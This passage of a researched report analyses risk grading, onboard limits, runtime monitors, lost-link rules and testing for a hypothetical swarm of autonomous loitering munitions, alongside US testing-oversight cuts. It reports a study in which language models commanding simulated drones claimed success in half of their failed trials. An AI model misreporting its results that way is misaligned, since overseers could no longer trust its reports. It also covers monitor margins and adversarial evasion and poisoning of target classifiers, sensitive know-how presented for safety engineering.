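An optional appendix offers a test that is easier to apply to learned software. It counts the independent safeguards that remain after the software errs. If a defect could contribute to a Catastrophic accident and no safeguard remains, the risk is High. With one safeguard or human action left it is Serious, with two it is Medium, and with three it is Low. For example, if a munition mistakes a crane lorry inside the box for a launcher, the geofence won't prevent the strike because the munition is within its permitted area. The only remaining safeguard is the operator's ability to abort, so the risk is Serious. If an enemy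 jams the radio, the operator can't abort and the risk becomes High.

### Five levels for military AI

The American matrix grades individual hazards, while Shanahan's *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* grades whole systems. It builds on a model by Ravi Panwar, a retired Indian Army lieutenant general, who describes it in a chapter of Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024). Specialists from several countries refined the model in unofficial talks. The model separates weapons from decision support, then divides each group by risk.

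| Level | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excessive-risk weapons | Weapons so dangerous that nearly all states think nobody should use them, or even develop them | AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons |
| 2. High-risk permitted weapons | Weapons that need the most stringent safeguards | A fully autonomous lethal weapon that makes its decisions on board |
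| 3. Medium-risk permitted weapons | Weapons that need rigorous testing but fewer extra safeguards | Normally, any purely defensive autonomous weapon |
| 4. Critical decision support | Software directly connected to fighting | A generative model that plans attacks |
| 5. Non-critical decision support | Software with no direct connection to fighting | Personnel or finance software |

Assessors choose among the first three levels by considering how predictable, reliable, explainable, transparent and biased the system is. They also ask whether it decides on board, over a network or as part of a swarm, how autonomous it is, whether it is lethal or nuclear, whether its effects are reversible, and whether it is mainly offensive or defensive. They also consider circumstances such as urgency, the maturity of the technology and the consequences of going without it.

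The 20 munitions belong in level 2. They are lethal and fully autonomous, each makes its decisions on board, and nobody can reverse a warhead's effects. They are hardly "purely defensive", even if a commander might call them defensive, because they protect friendly aircraft by searching enemy territory for something to destroy. A program that only advised the commander where to place the search box would be in level 4.

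A level 2 grade has fewer set consequences than a High in the American matrix. It requires stricter safeguards but does not specify what they are or who must sign off. Shanahan wrote in 2024 that he could find no formal risk management scheme for military AI. Tradewind's *DAGR*, a Pentagon guide to AI risk, partly fills this gap, but it only recommends practices.

It is also doubtful that decision support should rank below every permitted weapon. Shanahan suggests that armed forces might tolerate more risk from critical decision support than from weapons, presumably because a person must still act on the advice. But a targeting program that is wrong about one type of building could misdirect hundreds of strikes, while a faulty munition affects only one. If crews approve the program's proposals without examining them, as critics allege of Israel's Habsora, level 4 seems too lenient.

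### A framework from climate science

Blanchard and colleagues examine the causes of a risk before grading it. They adapted their method from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because climate risks also depend heavily on context and on factors that affect one another. The method has four determinants of risk. Hazard is the source of harm, in this case a fallible classifier attached to a warhead that can stay airborne for 40 minutes. Exposure covers everyone and everything within reach, such as the farmers, drivers and friendly vehicles in the box. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easy to harm, such as having only one road out. Response covers measures that reduce the harm, including the geofence and the operator's power to abort.

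Each determinant has components, called drivers, which can interact. Drivers aggregate when independent causes add up, as when a faulty fuse and a classifier error each raise the chance of a civilian death. They compound when they affect the risk in combination. For example, families might flee a battle in lorries with tarpaulins over their belongings, so that more vehicles enter the box and more of them look like launchers.

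Drivers cascade when one sets off another. Suppose a munition correctly destroys a launcher beside a village and starts a fire. A fire engine arrives and raises its ladder, which another munition misidentifies as a missile tube. The second munition destroys the fire engine, and the fire spreads. An estimate of 1 error in 500 sorties would not account for this risk if every trial sortie began with an undisturbed landscape. The American standard includes instructions for engineers to analyse combinations of hardware, software and human error, but it has no comparable way to describe how a weapon's own success can endanger people.

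The framework also covers risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to deploy it before testers have finished, or allies following different rules. It includes risks that regulation creates, since an overly strict rule might prevent the use of a weapon that would have spared civilians.

Blanchard and colleagues then put the results into their own sample matrix, which divides likelihood into fifths. The unit of counting matters even more here. If killing civilians counts as "major" harm, the risk in the running example is Low when counted per sortie (0.2%) and Extreme when counted per 1,000 sorties (86%). A munition that attacked the wrong thing on one sortie in six would also be rated Low, though no armed force should accept that error rate. They present the matrix as a starting point and acknowledge published criticism of such tools, but its bands are much too coarse for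 weapons.

Their treatment of weak evidence is more useful. They rate the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, and can treat a low probability based on weak knowledge the same as a higher one based on strong knowledge. If the 1 in 500 estimate came from a few trials in one desert, an assessor could move it up a band, which would raise the grade per sortie from Low to High.

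The last step is to decide how much risk a community is willing to take, for which they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and C is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in the given case. A and B are the general weights that the community gives to the principle and the interest. If I is 4, C is 2, and A and B are equal, W is 2, which favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues don't supply real scores, because people could see them as arbitrary and states have not agreed on any. They want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian groups to decide how much risk is tolerable, but concede that it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. The formula may be most useful for making people state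 the value judgements that a matrix leaves implicit.

### Guesswork, defensive weapons and the place of use

The example is invented, so its rate of 1 in 500 can be exact. A real programme would have to estimate the rate from results at a few test sites, and an enemy could use decoys that were not tested there. Small differences in the estimate can change the risk level, since a rate of 1 in 900 per sortie is High and 1 in 1,100 is Serious. Programme staff who want a quicker signature therefore have a reason to prefer the second estimate.

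Where data are lacking, 882E allows assessors to describe probability in words, and its software index does not use probability at all. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) proposes adding system-theoretic process analysis, which also needs no failure rates. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each action, identify which actions would be unsafe, and work out how each might come about. For the munitions, one unsafe action would be an abort command that arrives after the dive has become irreversible. These methods help engineers decide what to fix, although they cannot grade failures that nobody listed. Somebody still has to choose whether to call a risk High or Serious, and an official has to accept it. Counting the remaining safeguards seems a better basis for that choice than a failure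 rate that nobody can justify.

Shanahan's rule that purely defensive autonomous weapons are normally medium risk is also questionable. A ship-defence gun in a strait full of airliners and fishing boats could kill more civilians than the 20 munitions would over an empty desert. In the American matrix, shooting down an airliner is Catastrophic even if the weapon is defensive.

Shanahan's rule does allow exceptions, since he wrote "normally" and his other criteria let an assessor raise the risk level. If a defensive weapon does not fire, its own crew may die, which is a stronger reason to accept some risk than a missed chance to attack. But assessors could directly grade the features that make the existing gun fairly safe, such as its short range and simple rules. A long-range system with a learned classifier would then no longer get the same credit as the gun for being labelled "defensive".

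A grade fixed at the design stage can also be wrong for the place where the weapon is used. Suppose each crane lorry in the box adds a 1 in 5,000 chance that a given munition will attack it. With one lorry in the box, the chance of this per sortie is Remote and the grade is Serious. With 30 lorries, the chance is about 0.6% and the grade is High, even though the munition is the same.

As written, none of the schemes makes this mistake. The American standard provides for new assessments for particular events and configurations, and another NDIA briefing says that a risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. Shanahan asks assessors to consider the operational context, and Blanchard and colleagues treat exposure as part of the risk.

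The launch crew can see the lorries but cannot accept a High risk. The acceptance would be more useful if it set a condition the crew could check, such as no more than four crane lorries in the latest pictures of the box. With four, the chance of a wrong attack is about 0.08% per sortie, so the grade is still Serious. If the crew counted a fifth lorry, the acceptance would no longer cover the launch.

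## Technical limits built into the weapon

A condition such as "no more than four crane lorries" binds only the launch crew. After launch, the only limits certain to apply are those built into each munition. Engineers have to express these limits as numbers that an onboard computer can compare with measurements.

### Writing the envelope down

Test reports describe an operating envelope in words, tables and maps. The munition needs a much shorter version that lists a limit for each condition, the sensor or clock that measures the condition, and the action to take when the limit is reached. The munition has no sensor for some conditions, such as the absence of types of decoy that were never tested. These conditions are listed only in the report, and people have to deal with them before launch.

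*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, recommends restricting a weapon's type of target, task, area, duration and effects, and building in a way to deactivate it. The table applies most of these measures to the 20 munitions, with example settings.

| Limit | Possible setting | What the munition relies on |
|---|---|---|
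| Area | Stay inside the 6 km by 6 km box | Its estimate of its own position |
| Time | Start no attack more than 30 minutes after launch | An onboard clock |
| Target type | Attack only objects that score above a threshold as launchers | The classifier's own score |
| Number of engagements | One per munition, six for the whole group | Its single warhead; messages from the other munitions |
| Weapon effect | A small warhead with a fixed fuse setting | Nothing in flight; the crew loads it before launch |

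The time limit is easy to enforce but protects less than it seems to, because a lorry can cross the weapon's whole permitted area in ten minutes. Allowing attacks only in the first ten minutes would leave less time for the crew's information to go out of date, but the weapon could not attack during the remaining three quarters of its flight.

Each munition can attack only once because it has one warhead. Limiting the whole group to six attacks is harder, since the munitions have to signal each other when they attack, and an enemy who jams those signals could keep the count on all 20 below six even after six have struck. The crew could instead arm six munitions and send the other 14 only to search. That cap needs no radio and, like the small warhead, holds regardless of the classifier's output. But the nearest armed munition might be 200 seconds away on the far side of the box, and the launcher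 may have driven off before the munition arrives.

### What happens at a limit

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive does not define "terminate", so engineers must work out what it means for an aircraft that carries explosives and cannot stop in mid-air.

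The mildest response is to break off the dive and go back to searching, which is possible only while the munition has enough height to level out. Suppose it dives at 45 degrees and a steady 30 metres a second, and can pull 2 g. It needs about 24 m of height to level out, so it must begin at least 1.1 seconds before it would hit the ground. If it checks for reasons to stop once a second, it may detect one that arises in the last two seconds too late to break off.

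Referring the decision to an operator brings back human judgement, but it requires a working link and an operator with time to review the request. If five munitions send requests within the same minute, one operator has an average of 12 seconds for each. The munition also needs a safe action to take while it waits, so this response has to be combined with one of the others.

Returning saves the munition if it can land. Flying to a landing site 18 km away takes ten minutes, so the munition would have to keep a quarter of its fuel in reserve throughout the mission. It would also carry a live warhead over everything between the box and the landing site, and the geofence would need an approved exit corridor.

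Disarming the warhead prevents it from detonating, but the aircraft still has to come down and can hurt anyone underneath. The warhead also remains on the ground, where a farmer could plough it up or an enemy could study it. Even so, disarming over an empty part of the box is probably the best last resort for a single-use munition, because the aircraft will run out of fuel anyway.

### A simple monitor over complex software

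Engineers enforce the weapon's limits with a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked component that tracks a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. The search software is poorly suited to enforcing the limits because they exist to guard against its errors.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces it to work by Lui Sha in 2001 and follows its spread into aircraft and spacecraft, where engineers generally call it runtime assurance. In the munitions it would repeat these steps every second:

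1. The complex controller, which includes the classifier, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor reads the munition's position, speed, heading and clock.
3. The monitor predicts what would happen if the controller kept control until the next check and a simple backup then took over.
4. If the predicted path stays within the limits, the monitor lets the controller's command through.
5. If it does not, the monitor hands control to the backup, which flies a fixed manoeuvre such as a level turn back into the box.
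6. The monitor returns control once the munition is safely inside again.

The backup is much less capable than the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because the safety case does not require them to do the same job. The munition's backup only has to turn, so engineers can check it thoroughly without understanding how the classifier recognises a launcher. A second copy of the complex software would be a worse backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, it could share the original's design faults.

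Designers also need to choose the rule for switching back carefully. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control only when the system is both safe and stable. Without a condition like this, a munition could turn away from the edge, switch back to its search software a second later, and head for the edge again.

A monitor can also intervene too often. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, note that recovery manoeuvres are safe by design but very likely to disrupt the mission. A munition that spent half its flight on unnecessary recovery manoeuvres would find few launchers, and its crew would want to switch the monitor off.

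### The backup must still be able to reach safety

A munition 20 m inside the fence and flying straight at it is within its limits, but no turn it can make will keep it there. The monitor therefore has to ask whether the backup could still save the situation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as a calculation. Let x be the aircraft's present state, meaning its position, speed, heading and so on, and let h(x) be zero or more whenever that state is within the limits. Let φ(t, x) be the state the aircraft would reach after flying the backup manoeuvre for t seconds. The monitor computes

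H(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the lowest value of h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }

T is how far ahead the monitor predicts, and h_b is zero or more when the aircraft is in a condition that the backup can maintain. If H(x) is zero or more, the aircraft can use the backup to reach such a condition without breaking a limit on the way.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, but it can stay in an area by circling. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) simulates an aircraft that uses circling as its backup, and counts it as safe if the circle's centre is inside the fence and at least the turn radius plus a margin away from it. The munitions can circle only until their fuel runs out, so their backup also needs a final step, such as disarming and descending inside the fence.

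### An F-16 and simulated drones

Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the complex controller and tried to break the limits. These were a geofence, an altitude range of about 5,700 to 6,900 metres, and a load on the aircraft of between 0.2 and 4 g. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

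Guardrails blends the two sets of commands, whereas a Simplex monitor would switch between them. The backup's share of control is e^(−βH), which is nearly zero when the aircraft is far from danger and rises to one at the edge of the region from which the backup can still save it. The constant β determines how abruptly control shifts to the backup.

Over five flights, the aircraft met all 14 test points. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to cross the fence and the floor and to exceed the load limit. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor, but it exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor capped the command and the real controls behaved in more complex ways than the monitor's model of them. The aircraft also oscillated up and down near the altitude limits, and the monitor intervened relatively far above the floor.

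A hostile pilot makes the test demanding, so the results are good evidence that a monitor can keep a fast aircraft inside a fence without information about the pilot's intentions. But fourteen successes are too few to establish a very low failure rate, and the lead author runs a company that sells this kind of technology. The pilot was also human. The evidence on learned software comes from a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), in which a neural network flew the same aircraft with an earlier kind of monitor.

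*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports trials in which eleven large language models, the type of software behind chatbots, commanded simulated drones through a separate server that checked every command against fixed rules. In 110 trials, the researchers told a model to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted zone. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server refused the command in the other 62, so no drone left the zone. When the researchers ran the same mission through a similar server without a geofence, the rule that keeps drones inside the zone, drones left it in 9 of 30 trials.

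This server mostly refuses commands and does not take over the aircraft. That suits a quadcopter, which can hover when it gets no new order, but a fixed-wing munition would keep flying towards the edge of the geofence. The server also ran on the ground, whereas the munitions would need the monitor on board so that it still worked if the link was lost. Simple rules can have faults too. In testing, Ramos Silva and Burke found and fixed a height check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence.

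### How much of the box the margin costs

The munitions' monitor has to act before the edge, and three distances determine how far before. At 30 metres a second, a munition travels 30 m between one-second checks. Suppose its position estimate can be wrong by 50 m. It then needs room to turn, and the radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and φ is the bank angle. At 30 degrees of bank this gives 900 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 159 m. A munition flying straight at the fence gets one radius closer before it is flying parallel to it.

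The sum is 239 m, so the monitor needs an inner boundary about 240 m inside the outer one. The inner box is 5.52 km on each side and covers 30.5 of the original 36 square kilometres, a loss of about 15%. The munitions cannot fly over the strip between the two boundaries while searching, although their cameras can see into it. An enemy who learned of the margin might park launchers there.

Engineers can recover some of the lost area. Banking at 45 degrees cuts the turning radius to 92 m and the lost area to 11%, but the wings must then carry 1.41 times the munition's weight, up from 1.15 times. Checking the munition's position ten times a second shortens the margin by 27 m. The size of the box matters more than either change, since the same 240 m margin would take up 42% of a box 2 km across.

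The calculation is also optimistic because it ignores the time the munition takes to roll into the turn and, like the F-16 monitor's model, ignores wind. A wind of 10 metres a second blowing towards the fence would carry the munition about 90 m further during the turn and another 10 m between checks. With a margin of 340 m, the loss is 21%.

The problem is worse at corners, because a munition flying diagonally into one has to turn away from two sides. Whichever way it turns, it travels about 1.7 turning radii, or 271 m, towards one of them. A monitor that checked only the 240 m line could let the munition cross the boundary by roughly 100 m, even in still air. Rounding off the inner corners or predicting the whole turn with the formula for H would prevent this.

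If jamming cuts off satellite navigation, the munition must estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows. Suppose it grows by a metre every second. After ten minutes the error is 650 m, the margin is 839 m and nearly half the box is out of bounds. A well-designed monitor would shrink the inner box as the error grew and end the mission when too little of the box was left. It could not do this if false signals caused the munition to treat its position estimate as still accurate.

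### What a monitor cannot measure

The F-16 monitor dealt with position, height and load, which instruments measure fairly directly. The drone server checked coordinates, heights and speeds, and Ramos Silva and Burke state that their results assume correct telemetry. Neither trial included a limit like "attack only launchers", which matters most to the driver of a crane lorry that a weapon could mistake for a launcher.

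The munition can identify launchers only through its classifier, so a monitor that requires a classifier score of at least 0.95 relies on the component it is supposed to check. Raising the threshold will prevent doubtful attacks, along with some correct ones, but not attacks based on a wrong identification with a high score. If the classifier has learned to treat a raised crane as a missile tube, for example, a lorry carrying one may score 0.99.

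Ramos Silva and Burke found that such self-reporting can be unreliable. Of their 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, and the language model reported success in half of those failures. They therefore judged every flight from separate flight records. An image classifier is a different kind of software, but the same precaution applies. However, a separate source of information about the target is harder to find for the munitions.

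A second classifier would help only if it made different mistakes, and one trained on the same pictures probably would not. *Synergistic Simplex*, which extends the Simplex idea from steering to perception, recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For example, a munition could measure an object's length and be programmed not to attack anything shorter than a launcher. That would protect cars but do little for the crane lorry or the school bus, which are about as long as a launcher.

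A stronger check would require the target to be transmitting on a military radar frequency, as the Harpy's targets do. This would exclude crane lorries, but also many launchers, since their radar may be on another vehicle or switched off. The cameras were supposed to find exactly those launchers. A more independent check seems likely to exclude more real targets.

No sensor measures whether an attack is proportionate, because sensor data does not include the military value of destroying a launcher on a given day. Engineers can replace some of that judgement with limits on where the weapon may attack. If planners draw a 300 m circle around every known house, the monitor can keep attacks out of those circles as reliably as it keeps the munition inside its permitted area. It will not protect a family camping in a field, and it will block an attack on a launcher inside a circle even if that launcher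 is about to fire at an airliner.

The monitor should enforce exclusion zones and limits on area and time, which it can be trusted to do. People should set those limits so that a classifier's mistakes would do little harm. The monitor offers little protection on a mission that depends on the munition telling launchers from buses in a busy town.

### When the radio link fails

The US rule on time and area allows a munition that has lost its communications link to keep attacking within those limits, even though nobody can stop it. If it reaches either limit, it must terminate the engagement because it cannot receive further instructions from the operator. The Department of Defense requires designers to plan for failures caused by jamming and degraded communications, but lets them decide how the weapon should respond.

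The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that nobody had already selected. The 2023 directive has no such clause, although it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. The White House has ordered yearly reviews of the directive, which would be an opportunity to restore the clause and extend it to autonomous weapons.

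Existing weapons differ in what they do when the link to the operator fails. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets, and drones that lost the signal could adjust their paths and prioritise targets using their cameras. Russia's V2U reportedly selects targets without any operator.

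For the 20 munitions, the main choices are these:

| Response to a lost link | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Keep searching and attacking | Nobody can call off a mistake; by the American count of remaining safeguards, the risk to a crane lorry rises from Serious to High |
| Finish only attacks that the operator has approved | Launchers found after the link fails survive, and an approved attack continues even if a bus pulls up alongside |
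| Circle and wait | Five minutes of waiting uses an eighth of the flight time, and a circling aircraft is easy to shoot down |
| Return to land | The munition needs a fuel reserve and a safe corridor, and the mission ends |
| Disarm and come down | The force loses the munition, and one jammer could defeat all 20 |

Every setting for how the munitions respond to jamming has a drawback. If jamming stops the attack, the enemy has a reason to jam, and an air-defence unit is likely to have jammers. Continuing the attack removes that reason, but the munitions then act without the operator exactly when the enemy is trying hardest to confuse them.

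Flying and attacking need not follow the same rule, however. In another of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, a drone completed a 37.8-minute survey even though the program that had started it was disconnected for four minutes. Continuing was right because the worst outcome was a wasted flight. The munitions could likewise keep searching without a link and record what they find, but their permission to attack would expire.

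The crew's radio could renew that permission automatically, for three minutes at a time. A short break in the signal would change nothing, but during a longer one the munitions could only observe, not attack, until contact returned or their fuel ran low. A lorry moving at 10 metres a second travels 1.8 km in three minutes, so the operator's last look at the traffic would still be roughly valid when the permission expired. Under steady jamming, the munitions would destroy no launchers. A commander who needs them to attack anyway would have to accept the High risk before launch, ideally for a box where nobody lives.

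## Testing the limits and monitoring them in service

A commander who accepts that risk relies on predictions that the geofence will hold and that only about one sortie in 500 will end in a wrong attack. Armed forces check such predictions through test and evaluation, which combines trials, analysis and simulation. The geofence is easier to check, because testers can repeatedly fly a munition at the boundary, as the F-16 pilot did. Wrong attacks are rare and depend on what happens to be on the ground, so testers could fly for months without seeing one and still know little about how often they happen.

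### From one component to a whole operation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to start with single components and build up to the complete weapon. It estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action, too many to test on the complete weapon.

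The image classifier is the part of the munitions that most needs testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires four sets of data. Developers train the software on the first set, tune it with the second, and share the third with testers so that both measure the same thing. Testers keep the fourth to themselves, because a developer who could see it might tune the classifier until it passed, perhaps without meaning to. The fourth set shares no pictures with the others and includes conditions new to the software.

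The mix of vehicles in the test pictures matters as much as keeping the pictures secret. Suppose an early version of the classifier recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. In a test with 1,000 of each, it labels 950 launchers and 10 other vehicles as launchers, so 99% of those labels are right. In a box with five launchers and 500 other vehicles, it would label about five launchers and five other vehicles as launchers, so about half of those labels would be right.

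Engineers next fly the software through simulated missions, which run far faster than real time but may model conditions such as snow inaccurately. The guidebook therefore recommends using large batches of simulations to find where performance starts to fail, then flying live trials under those conditions. If the two disagree, the simulation probably rests on a wrong assumption, and engineers have to correct it and run the batch again. They also need to check the software's timing on the munition's own computer, because a monitor that took two seconds per check instead of one would need another 30 m of margin inside the fence.

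In developmental trials, a real munition flies over a closed range where the test team controls everything it encounters. Even preparing for these trials can expose faults. The guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes when a team applied system-theoretic process analysis, the method that looks for unsafe control actions, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. One was that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely from the software to a human might be unsafe. Testers should therefore check whether the munitions' backup turn is safe too.

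In operational trials, ordinary crews use the weapon on a realistic mission against an opposing force that is free to adapt. If the munitions do well on the first day, the opposing force should be able to move its decoys, jam the radio and repaint its launchers before the second. The trials can also test procedural limits. For example, testers could hide a fifth crane lorry under trees and see whether the launch crew notices that the risk acceptance no longer applies. Under the manual, evaluators should also check whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly.

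### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a munition makes a wrong attack with probability p on each sortie, and the sorties are independent. The chance that n sorties all go well is (1 − p)^n. If testers see n clean sorties, the highest error rate they cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table gives the number of clean sorties needed for each of four claims, and the flying time if each sortie lasts 40 minutes.

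| Claim about the error rate | Clean sorties needed | Flying time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 199 hours |
| Below 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 998 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,997 hours |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 228 years |

The last row is roughly the rate that would bring the risk of a 1,000-sortie campaign down to Serious on the American risk matrix, but no test programme could demonstrate a rate that low by flying.

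These numbers assume no wrong attacks. After one wrong attack, testers would need about 2,370 sorties in all to support "below 1 in 500". Even a good munition that makes a wrong attack only once in 5,000 sorties has a 26% chance of at least one in 1,497 sorties. Managers of a late programme will be tempted to blame a single error on the test range and leave it out of the count, so testers should define what counts as a failure before the first flight.

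The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but 20 munitions with the same classifier in the same box are not. If they all see the same lorries in the same light, 1,500 sorties flown as 75 launches of 20 might provide little more evidence than 75 independent trials. Seventy-five trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 25. Testers would learn more from sending fewer munitions to many different places.

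### What an average hides

An average error rate describes the mix of conditions in the trials. The figure of 1 in 500 could come from 3,000 trial sorties like these, in which an error means any attack on something other than a launcher:

| Condition | Trial sorties | Error rate | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error in a launch of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 2,700 | 1 in 5,400 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
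| Dusk | 150 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Snow | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 33% |
| Enemy decoys | 50 | 1 in 25 | 2 | 56% |
| All together | 3,000 | 1 in 500 | 6 | 3.9% |

The launch probabilities are based on the assumption that errors are independent. A commander who launches in snow and has been told "1 in 500" is using a probability ten times too low. If half of a winter campaign's sorties took place in snow and half in clear daylight, the average would be about 1 in 100, with no change to the munition. An attack on a decoy may only waste a warhead, but it could also harm civilians if the enemy has put the decoy next to a farmhouse.

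Running only a few trials in a bad condition also gives weak evidence about how the system performs in it. If all 50 decoy sorties had gone well, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below 1 in 17. The operating envelope should therefore give a separate result and number of trials for each condition, and exclude conditions with too few trials.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with four settings each make more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. This technique, called combinatorial testing, is good at finding faults that appear only when two conditions coincide, such as dusk and snow. It would miss many faults that need three conditions together, and it cannot measure how often a rare error happens.

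Testing in one place can even make a weapon worse elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon trained on pictures from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Each time engineers adjust it to do better in the European trials, they may fit it more closely to Europe and make it perform worse in tropical places, even though its training data included them. The researchers give no figure for the drop, which would differ between classifiers, so testers have to measure it for each weapon and region.

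### An enemy who looks for the worst case

The 3/n rule works only if future sorties resemble the trials, but an enemy will search for conditions that make the weapon fail. If a disarmed munition lands intact, enemy engineers could copy its classifier, test it on thousands of altered pictures of a launcher, and keep each change that lowers the score. They may eventually find a paint pattern or an arrangement of tarpaulins that makes the classifier misidentify the launcher as a lorry. The 1,497 clean sorties would provide no evidence about how the weapon handles that disguise, because nobody used it in the trials.

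Hiding a launcher deprives the attacker of a target. A pattern that makes an ordinary lorry score 0.99 as a target is more dangerous for civilians, because it would draw munitions onto the lorry.

The manual requires tests of survivability and lethality to cover evasion (deceiving the software), interrogation (querying it for information) and data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test it). A fair test of the munitions would give a "red team" (testers who play the enemy) a copy of the classifier and plenty of time. If the team fails to fool the classifier in a week, that is weak evidence that an enemy with six months would also fail. The guidebook acknowledges that adversarial tests depend on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong.

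### American guidance and the office that applies it

The manual is binding and the guidebook is only advisory, but both leave gaps. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as the munitions' classifier did. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, though the department plans to update it when test procedures for these mature. The guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. Neither document therefore covers a generative model that proposes targets, even if an officer approves hundreds of its proposals.

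As a partial remedy, Congress has used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to require the Pentagon to complete a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting program with 40 users might escape assessment. Programmes also have to follow the guidance that exists. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report in which congressional auditors said that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

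The office meant to notice such problems is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members, expecting to save $300 million a year. Accounts of its earlier size differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) puts it at 94 employees, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled.

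*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional auditors at GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts recovered from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes had ended or merged with others. But according to Breaking Defense, the staff who assess weapons told GAO that they each had more programmes, or had programmes in fields they did not know. They also said that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

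Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track get particularly little scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this oversight. The office's staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests.

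CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do the required work, especially the annual report. He was too pessimistic about the annual report, since the office issued DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. Outsiders may see less of such reports in future. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the office's reports and oversight lists had become far less accessible, and archived copies itself. In August, Terrill (2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped public weapons testing reports (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

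The cuts seem more likely to affect the safety of autonomous weapons than of many conventional ones. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might not affect safety, which is plausible for many conventional weapons because the services run the tests and the office provides a second opinion. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive also has the office set the standards for collecting data after fielding and direct some of the tests that follow a change. A service must test its autonomous weapons even without the office's oversight, but a service that wants a weapon quickly would then be largely responsible for judging its own tests.

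### Testing in the field

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that a smaller test office could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

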